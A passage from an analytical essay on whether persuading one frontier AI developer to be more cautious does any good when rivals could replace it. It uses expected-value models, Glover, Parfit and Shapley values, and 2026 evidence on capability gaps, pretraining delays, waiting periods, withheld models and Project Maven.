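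Under weaker versions of the replaceability argument, persuading A can still do good. Let q be 0.4, a 0.8, r 0.6, D 0.05 and m zero. Before anyone persuades A, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. If the extra care lowers A's chance of being decisive from 0.4 to 0.35, the benefit is 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 and the loss from displacement is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, for a net gain of 0.0075. If the extra care takes A out of the race altogether, d is 0.4, A's improvement is never used, and the expected value falls by 0.08.

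The break-even point lies between these two cases. With m at zero, it is

d = qD / (D + a − r) = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08

This is a fifth of A's original chance of being decisive. The fraction is the same for any value of q, because dividing both sides by q leaves D / (D + a − r). So if rivals don't imitate A, whether persuading it does good or harm depends on what share of its influence it would lose by changing, not on how likely it is to be decisive. The value of q affects only the amount of good or harm.

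Even a little imitation changes these results substantially, because the rivals together are more likely to be decisive than A is. If the rivals improve by 0.01, a fifth as much as A does, the gain at d = 0.05 rises from 0.0075 to 0.014. Evidence on the likely size of d and m comes later.

The same algebra works for harms that don't depend on a single decisive company. If a model gives its users bad medical advice, for instance, q can stand for A's share of users rather than its chance of being decisive, and d for the share A loses to competitors by being more careful.

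### Stopping alone as a bad bet

The values 0.8 and 0.6 come from a comment by Roger Dearnaley under a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Dearnaley was defending Anthropic's position, which he paraphrases as asking all the frontier companies, including itself, to slow down, but refusing to stop on its own. He writes that stopping unilaterally is "a bad bet" if you think things have about an 80% chance of going right when you build advanced AI quickly, but only about a 60% chance when anyone else in the race does. He offers these numbers as estimates that somebody might hold, though he notes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%.

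In the model, a company that stops gives up its whole chance of being decisive, so d equals q and the change is m − q(a − r). If A was certain to be decisive, stopping loses 0.2, the difference between Dearnaley's two figures. At q = 0.4, it loses 0.08 unless A's example improves the rivals by at least that much.

Dearnaley's comparison assumes that somebody will build the technology quickly. Suppose instead that when A stops, no rival takes its place with probability g, and that the outcome is then worth 0.9. Stopping is as good as continuing when g × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.8 − 0.6, so g = 2/3. That condition is hard to meet, but a rival's late arrival may also have some value. If researchers use the extra months to learn how to control such systems, r rises for everyone, which has the same effect in the model as imitation.

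Another commenter, Afterimage, replied that Amodei probably thinks the risk is far lower if Anthropic gets there first with him in charge, possibly under 1%. This is a guess about what Amodei believes. If a is 0.99, persuasion can improve the outcome under A by at most 0.01. With r still at 0.6, the break-even value of d falls from 0.08 to 0.01, so A should refuse any precaution that reduces its chance of being decisive by more than a fortieth. A company that is nearly sure of itself will see almost no reason to accept advice that slows it down, even if its confidence is misplaced.

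### If the developer is not the better one

The calculations so far assume that A is better than its rivals by 0.2. The table gives the effect of persuading A when that is true, when A is no better than its rivals, and when A has the comparison backwards, with true values of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for its rivals. As before, q is 0.4, D is 0.05 and m is zero.

| Loss in A's chance of being decisive (d) | A better by 0.2 | A and rivals equal | A worse by 0.2 |
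|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | +0.0075 | +0.0175 | +0.0275 |
| 0.08 | 0 | +0.016 | +0.032 |
| 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |

If the companies are equally good, the world is no worse off when a competitor displaces A. Persuading A to be more careful then does good as long as A still has any chance of being decisive, and does no harm if A loses that chance. If A is the worse company, slowing it down is a benefit in itself, and the strongest reason to ask it to stop is that a competitor would take its place.

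So the objection that caution will hand the future to somebody worse depends heavily on a − r, the quantity companies are worst placed to judge. As Felstead remarked, the labs can't all be right about being the most careful. An outsider who can't tell which company is better can use the expected gap. If there is a 75% chance that A is better by 0.2 and a 25% chance that it is worse by 0.2, the expected gap is 0.1, and the break-even value of d rises from 0.08 to about 0.13. At even odds the expected gap is zero, as in the middle column.

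The philosopher James Christensen examines the same kind of claim about the arms trade in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*. British ministers defended selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen by saying that the sales gave Britain influence, which it used to make Saudi conduct less brutal. Christensen argues that this defence works only if the Backup Supplier, his term for the country that would sell the weapons if Britain didn't, would restrain the Saudis less than Britain does.

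Nobody knows for certain who the Backup Supplier would be, and Christensen thinks this uncertainty counts against the seller. Arming a regime that bombs civilians is wrong unless something justifies it, so the seller has to show that it isn't making matters worse. If the Backup Supplier might have been a country that sets fairly strict conditions, Britain has to do more good to be confident of an improvement. AI companies would dispute that their work is wrong unless something justifies it. But a company whose own chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 15% or more can hardly expect others to trust, without evidence, that it is better than the developer that would replace it.

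Christensen adds that, besides being better than the replacement, Britain must do enough good through its influence to make up for the harm its participation causes. Cheaper British weapons may let the Saudis buy more, the sales weaken a new arms trade treaty, and a country that keeps selling gives up the chance to persuade others to stop.

In the AI example, the expected value with A in the race is 0.68. If A had never entered, a rival would certainly have been decisive, so A's entry did good only if the rivals on their own would have produced an outcome worth less than 0.68. Zarkesh complained that Anthropic's belief in its own caution has sped up the race. If competition from A has lowered the value of the outcome the rivals would produce from, say, 0.7 to 0.6, the world would have been better off without A, even though A is now much better than its rivals.

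That doesn't mean A should leave, because its rivals may not slow down again once it has gone. If they stay at 0.6, its departure makes things even worse. A company that should not have entered the race may therefore still be right to stay in it.

### When any one of three would be enough

Sometimes no single developer's choice determines whether a harm occurs. Suppose that A, B and C each have a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and each is about to publish it for anyone to download. One release is enough to do all the harm. If A holds back, B and C will still publish, so A's choice makes no difference, and the same is true of B and C. Yet if all three held back, there would be no harm. Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined, because it has more causes than it needs. Kagan (2011) describes the wider puzzle, in which the results are bad if enough people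 act in a certain way, even though what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

Jonathan Glover wrote a well-known paper on this in 1975, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". The Polish version, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), begins with a scientist who, like Williams's George, can truthfully say that somebody else will work on chemical weapons if he doesn't. Glover thinks this argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their results. He also notes that it would excuse even working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do it.

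Part of his answer is to separate two kinds of threshold. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold, where one vote either changes the winner or does nothing. Wasting electricity during a shortage is different because each heater lengthens everyone's power cut by an amount too small to notice, and these amounts add up.

Glover illustrates this with a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the bandits eat just as much and the villagers again get nothing, but now no bandit noticeably harms any villager. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should hold each person responsible for a fraction of it rather than for none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference*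 (2021), course notes on the paper, explains that under this principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for the loss of one villager's lunch.

AI companies can cause harm in both ways. If each company's spending makes the others hurry a little more, the pressure is a matter of degree and every company contributes a share. The release of the virus model has an absolute threshold, so divisibility doesn't apply. For that kind of case, Glover relies on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do something more useful. His refusal may also make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too.

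Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking it. He says it would matter much more if someone like Bertrand Russell refused. A frontier developer is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, since its rivals, its customers and several governments all notice what it does, though they may not change their own behavior in response.

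Politicians use the same excuse for selling arms to brutal governments when they say the victims would have been no better off without the sale. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) calls this the inconsequence argument and objects that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. Before excusing anyone on that ground, it is worth checking whether the harm really is overdetermined, since three releases of a virus model might reach more people than one, or reach them sooner.

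In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a case in which the harm really is the same whatever one person does. Two people shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person makes any difference, given what the other does, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

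This needs a limit on who belongs to the set. Parfit would also have survived if both killers and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the murderers. Parfit says the responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the virus example, that group is A, B and C. A company without such a model, like Astaire, is not part of the group, even if it often talks about racing.

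### Dividing the harm with Shapley values

Under Parfit's principle, the three companies are responsible together, but the principle doesn't specify each one's share of the harm. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, is one way to calculate that share. If the companies publish one after another, each adds some amount of harm at its turn. A company's share is the average of that amount over every possible order.

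With three companies there are six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. In each order, the first company causes all of the harm and the others add nothing. A goes first in two of the six, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or one third of the harm. B and C also get one third each.

Among effective altruists, the best-known argument for using this method instead of ordinary counterfactuals is Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019). One of its examples is close to the virus case. Ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first copy does 10 million units of damage, and the later ones add none. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other nine would have gone ahead anyway, but a Shapley value of minus 1 million.

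Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total effect. Suppose A, B and C have all agreed to hold back, but any one of them could still do the harm by publishing. Each company can truthfully say that it is preventing the whole disaster, so the three claims add up to three times the harm prevented. Shapley values always add up to the total, so each company gets a third of the credit here, just as it got a third of the blame before. Sempere points out that Shapley values also treat equivalent parties equally and don't depend on who acts first.

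He thinks Shapley values lead to better decisions, too. Twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10. If they want to maximise their counterfactual impact, they may all join the shared project, because each makes a difference of 100 there, but the total is also only 100. Their Shapley values in the shared project would be only 5 each, so people who maximise those would work separately and produce 200.

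This advice goes wrong when the others are already committed. If nineteen people have irrevocably joined the shared project, the twentieth should join and complete it, since working alone adds 10 units and joining adds 100. Parfit used similar cases against the idea that each person achieves an equal share of what a group achieves. In one, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. Four others are already going, and you could save ten different people by yourself. As a fifth rescuer you could claim a share of twenty lives, but if you go to the mine, those ten people die and no additional miners are saved. In another case, the mine needs you as the fourth rescuer, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share at the mine would be only twenty-five, but if you go elsewhere, a hundred miners die.

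Defenders of Shapley values can reply that we should treat choices already made as fixed and divide the credit only among people who are still deciding. That gives the right answers in these examples. It is harder to apply to AI companies because they repeatedly respond to each other. A competitor that has announced a release may still cancel it, and may be watching to see whether A goes first.

The result also depends on how we count the parties. If B splits into two companies that each publish the virus model, A's share of the harm falls from a third to a quarter, although A has done nothing different. In Sempere's example, an organisation that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if we treat the government as one party, and for about 45,000 if we treat it as ten agencies that are all necessary. A developer's share would also depend on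 whether we count its investors and chip suppliers. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) returns to Parfit's criticisms and outlines an impossibility theorem, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that every method of dividing value has some unsatisfactory feature.

Expected counterfactual impact is the better guide for someone deciding which company to persuade, because it estimates what will change if they succeed. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for instance to a foundation dividing credit for a joint campaign among the groups it funded. They also give a reason to hold A partly to blame even if B and C would have published anyway. But a Shapley value of one third for A doesn't mean that persuading A will prevent a third of the harm, since it will prevent none if B and C are certain to publish.

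### The chance that the others hold back

B and C are rarely certain to publish. Suppose that each holds back with probability p, independently of the other. If a campaigner persuades A to hold back when it would otherwise have published, this prevents the harm only if B and C both hold back too, which has probability p². If p is 0.5, the chance of preventing the harm is 25%. If p is 0.1, it is 1%. This chance falls quickly as the number of companies grows. With four other companies and p = 0.5, it is about 6%.

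Parfit came to think about overdetermination in much this way. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft written four years after his book, he withdrew the claim that we need to appeal to sets of acts. He said that the effects of single acts are enough once we take account of what each person has reason to believe. On this view, each person should hold back if doing so can't make things worse and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too. He added that this changes if holding back has a downside, because someone who holds back alone then makes things slightly worse, so each person needs to predict what the others will do.

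For AI companies, the downside of holding back is displacement, so we can combine the two calculations. Suppose the virus would lower the value of the outcome by 0.3, and that holding back reduces A's chance of being decisive in a later, more important matter by 0.05. If A would do better than its rivals in that matter by 0.2, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The expected benefit is 0.3 × p², which is 0.075 if p is 0.5 and 0.003 if p is 0.1. Persuading A is clearly worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second. The benefit equals the loss when p is about 0.18.

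A small chance of success is therefore no reason to give up if the stakes are high enough. Parfit listed ignoring tiny chances as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics, and gave the example of a nuclear engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. The same rule applies to small chances of doing harm, so a campaigner who takes seriously a 1% chance that B and C will both hold back must take equally seriously a 5% chance that A's restraint lets a worse company win.

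The assumption that B and C decide independently is probably the weakest part of this calculation. They face the same laws and the same public, and they may copy each other. If they always make the same choice, the chance that both hold back is p rather than p². At p = 0.1, that chance is 0.1 instead of 0.01, which makes persuading A ten times as valuable.

The effect also depends heavily on whether campaigners work on one company or all of them. If each of the three has a 10% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 0.1%. Raising one company's chance to 50% brings this to 0.5%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Raising all three to 50% brings it to 12.5%, a gain of 12.4 points, which is about ten times the 1.2 points we would get by adding up the gains from moving each company alone. A campaigner who looked at each company in isolation would conclude that none was worth much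 effort.

Companies can avoid some of the risk by making their promises conditional. Parfit considers an agreement in which each person promises to do their part provided that everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody who joins can be left holding back alone, and anyone who refuses knows the agreement will fail. Dearnaley describes Anthropic as willing to slow down with the others but not without them, which is roughly this kind of offer. Parfit thought it would be hard to get everyone in a large group to agree, and that people would have to trust each other's promises. There are few enough frontier developers for all of them to agree, but each would want a way to check that the others had stopped.

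## How soon a rival catches up

A company with a long lead could hold back for a while without a promise from anyone else. Premise 1 of the replaceability argument is that no developer has a lead long enough to matter. Several organisations measure the gaps between developers, and their estimates for 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months.

### The gaps in 2026

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes from the announcement of Anthropic's delay in pretraining, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that six weeks is a lot to give up in so close a race, so short gaps helped his case, but most of the independent measurements agree with him.

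Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In its data to the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, Google and Anthropic were two to three months behind OpenAI, and Meta less than four. The uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points, so the order of the companies is also in doubt.

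Chinese models are further behind. Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, show that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, and put it about eight months behind.

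Comparing closed models with open-weight ones is nearly the same as comparing American models with Chinese ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American developers keep theirs closed. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

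On hacking skills, however, the open models have been catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks these skills because they are among the most dangerous that a freely downloadable model could have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that require many steps.

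The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trails the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. The evidence is thin because CAISI had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion, that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report says that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but Stanford has no such interest, so its finding needs explaining.

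### Turning scores into months

Part of the explanation is that a small percentage difference in scores can represent months of progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 158.2. The difference is about 4%, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly six months to cover it. The zero on such a scale is also arbitrary, so a percentage difference means very little. But this doesn't explain why Stanford finds that the two countries have traded the lead while Epoch finds the United States ahead throughout, so they must also disagree about which tests matter.

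Epoch's figures depend on which date it counts from. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. But GPT-5 remained close to the best model available until November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Counting from the day the frontier moved past Kimi's level therefore gives a delay of about five months.

Epoch counts in the second way when it compares open and closed models, and it gives the open model the benefit of the doubt. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. If the open model beats the old leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This method gives the average lag of four months. If Epoch required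 the open model to have the higher score outright, the average would be six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months.

The same set of scores can therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on how it is counted. For the replaceability argument, it is most useful to count from when a developer first has a capability to when a rival has it too, because that is how long the world would have gone without it if the first developer had refrained. This method gives the longest gaps, but the gaps between American companies are short by any method.

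Epoch adds that its estimate probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't score a model that outsiders haven't tested.

Tests of finished work can show much larger differences than Epoch's index does. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In its November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model, against about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie.

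Those comparisons involve different OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra is the older one, and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored about 21%, so the doubled score may reflect one round of releases more than a lasting difference between the companies.

Scoring whole projects also magnifies small differences. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 92.5% of the time finishes 21% of projects, and one that gets each step right 95.6% of the time finishes 41%. An index that averages many short tests would score these two agents close together, but a customer who needs finished work would see a large difference between them.

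There is some evidence that Anthropic's lead in finished work was real even against OpenAI's newer model. Epoch graded recent models by hand that month on tasks from its own research, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The tasks come from one organisation, but these are the same two model versions that tie on the index. Customers can evidently still have a reason to prefer a developer's model when a rival matches it on most benchmarks.

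### Faster research and scarce chips

All of these gaps date from a period that may be ending, because AI does a growing share of AI research. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Measuring a rival's lag in months can miss when a leader starts to pull away. Suppose a leader is 7 points ahead of a rival and both improve by 14 points a year, so the rival is six months behind. If the leader's pace doubles and the rival's doesn't, the rival will be 14 points behind after six months and 21 points behind after a year. But after six months, Epoch's method would still put the rival six months behind, because the rival would only just have reached the level the leader had reached when its pace doubled. After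 a year, the method would put the rival nine months behind.

If both companies double their pace, the rival covers the same 7 points in three months instead of six. This halves the lead in calendar time, although neither company has gained on the other in capability. A waiting period that was safely shorter than the lead might then exceed it.

The outcome depends on whether rivals can get the same help. Any company can pay to use the leading public models, and American developers have similar tools of their own. Chinese developers are short of the chips needed to run large numbers of research agents and test the agents' ideas. Epoch estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

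American developers have also made distillation harder. Distillation is training a model on a better model's outputs, which lets a follower skip some of the leader's work. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is only slightly more than CAISI's April figure of eight months, so the forecast is that the gap will stay wide but not become unbridgeable.

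A rival short of chips can still catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It then has the finished model without repeating the training, and can run it on far fewer chips than training needed. A lead of 6 to 12 months over China therefore depends on the leader keeping its weights secure.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The two reasons Amodei gave for postponing pretraining from November 2026 to January were better protection for the next model's weights and better alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is a useful test of premise 1 because someone has tried to calculate its effect.

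The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

This is not proof of replaceability, because Anthropic itself, rather than OpenAI or Google, would make up 39 of the 42 days. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving training methods and running smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn. The new model arrives later than planned but is better than the November version would have been. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic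 overhang, and gives it as a reason for rules that restrict the use of new models rather than their training.

Almost the whole effect of a delay could disappear in this way even if the company had no competitors, so we can learn very little about what rivals do from the estimate of 2 to 3 days.

The group's model also leaves out much of what rivals might do. An example that Lifland links to, for a different policy, has a single American "Leading lab" and a Chinese developer, so it appears to represent the American frontier as one company rather than several that can overtake each other. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, explains in *AI Takeoff* that it treats growth in computing power as fixed in advance. It would not capture a competitor that responded to Anthropic's delay by buying more chips.

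The date when any company first has a dangerous capability depends heavily on the rivals' positions. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic and changes nothing, a delay at Anthropic does not postpone that date, even if Anthropic stops completely. If Anthropic is three months ahead and halts all its research for six weeks, the date moves back six weeks. Dearnaley, in his comment on the delay, says that safety problems also slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, neither company gained on the other, and a delay at both postpones the date by more than a delay at one.

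Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. In that case, the delay would have no counterfactual impact. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal that the delay was fake. Dearnaley pointed to steps that are harder to fake, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Those transfers may slow Anthropic down more than postponing the run does, but the estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the run.

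### Waiting periods

Amodei's other announced measure applies directly to the research that continued through the pretraining delay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is a voluntary experiment and binds only Anthropic. Amodei also proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period.

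annawang suggests how an auditor could enforce such a law. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each version of a new model, and for a fixed number of days it could use that version internally only for safety testing. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't escape by calling a much better model unfinished.

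Lifland gives estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. The superintelligence figures in the table are theirs, and the others are Lifland's.

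| Measure | Who is to follow it | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, for each frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, for each frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, for each frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
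| 60–90-day wait | All frontier developers, if it becomes law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | All frontier developers, if it becomes law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | All frontier developers, if it becomes law | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous because he assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but an experiment might not last that long.

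A wait before using each new model can postpone superintelligence by more than the length of one wait, because the delays add up. Each time, researchers spend longer working with the older model, so the next model also arrives later. The total delay is still shorter than the sum of the waits, because research continues during them. Häggström calculated that the 14-day pledge would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days if there were six more generations of models before the point of no return and no progress during any wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days, because they think the older model is only slightly worse, so two weeks without the new one loses little progress.

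If Anthropic alone adopted a 60-day wait, and if the estimate of 126 days is roughly right for a single company, it would fall about four months behind where it would otherwise have been. That is more than the two or three months between the leading American developers in Epoch's data from May. A loss of 37 days would be less than that gap, but still a large part of it.

If all American developers waited 60 days, the same four months would be well within their seven- or eight-month lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei argues more generally that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The size of the gap therefore gives Amodei a reason to want a law and to promise only two weeks on his own. Häggström, who supports SURA, doesn't accept any of this as an excuse for waiting on competitors.

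These estimates are also sensitive to how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's median date for automating nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. When ronbodkin changed an assumption about how fast AI learns to judge whether research has real value, which is hard to measure, the date moved to February 2029. That 19-month shift is much larger than any delay in the table. If AI models help researchers less than the group assumes, withholding the newest one from them for two weeks will presumably matter less too.

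### Two withheld models

Forecasts of this kind are hard to check, but developers have withheld models before, and we can see how long others took to match them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

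Others needed about six months to catch up. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. So premise 1 was true of GPT-2, even for people with modest resources, and OpenAI's full release in November gave the public little it didn't already have.

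OpenAI used the delay to study misuse with outside researchers and to build a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In surveys run by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version released in August. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and probably prevented little harm, because the text was far less dangerous than OpenAI had feared and nobody needed the extra time to fix a particular problem.

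Anthropic had a more specific reason to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, from general release. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and to maintainers of important open-source programs, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

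The lead over other American developers was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and AISI, which tested both models, found them about equally good at its cyber tasks. A prediction in early April that a competitor would soon have the same capability would have come true within the month.

But GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards against misuse, so its release did not give every attacker Mythos Preview's abilities. An open-weight model of the same ability would make them more widely available, since users can remove its safeguards. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months implies that such a model would arrive between August and November 2026. This projection is based on older models, and Kimi K3's weak results suggest that the model may arrive later. Defenders therefore had a few weeks before a second company had the capability, and probably several months before anyone could download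 a model with it.

Mozilla, for example, used some of that time to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and it shipped the fixes in April. Those flaws stay fixed even if another developer later releases an equally capable model. The time helped less with programs that have few or unpaid maintainers, because the model could find flaws much faster than they could fix them. Another month would have helped those maintainers more than it would have helped Mozilla.

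### What can be finished in time

A short delay is valuable if somebody can use it to finish something useful before a rival catches up, and if that work stays useful afterwards. Software patches meet both conditions. So would a test that finds a dangerous fault in a model, if the developer shares the result with companies that are about to make the same mistake. A few weeks might also decide who finishes first in cases where that determines the outcome.

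A delay of a few weeks helps very little when the remaining safety work needs years. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock reply that his waiting periods would provide far less time than that. Lifland thinks even two years may be too few. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and he concludes that the slowdown has to be international. On that view, premise 1 is right about any single country as well as any single developer.

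Anthropic's six-week delay may have been worth more than the estimate of 2 to 3 days suggests, because Anthropic planned to spend part of it improving security, a task it could finish. A Chinese group that stole the next model's weights could make up 6 to 12 months of research at once. If the improved security prevents even one such theft, the delay will have protected a lead several times as long as the delay itself.

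## Whether the replacement would choose the same

A rival that has caught up may still behave differently from the original developer. Premise 2 of the replaceability argument is that the rival would behave no better than the original developer would have if nobody had persuaded that developer to change. Military contracts are a good test of this premise because a company that turns one down leaves a specific job for others to take, and outsiders can sometimes find out who took it and on what terms.

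### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google worked on it under an 18-month contract. In April 2018, about 4,000 Google staff signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to the work, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

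Other companies were ready to take on the work before Google left. Anduril, a defence company co-founded by Palmer Luckey, won a Maven contract in 2018 (Engadget, *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract*, 2019). Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon took over, while AI News (2019) names the data-analysis firm Palantir and concludes that Google's withdrawal just meant someone else got the work.

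According to a later history in Lawfare, however, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended. A different company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. Palantir had been helping to build a platform for displaying Maven's results since 2018, so it was working alongside Google before Google left. The Pentagon kept what Google had built and divided the remaining work among several contractors, some of which it had already hired, so no single firm replaced Google.

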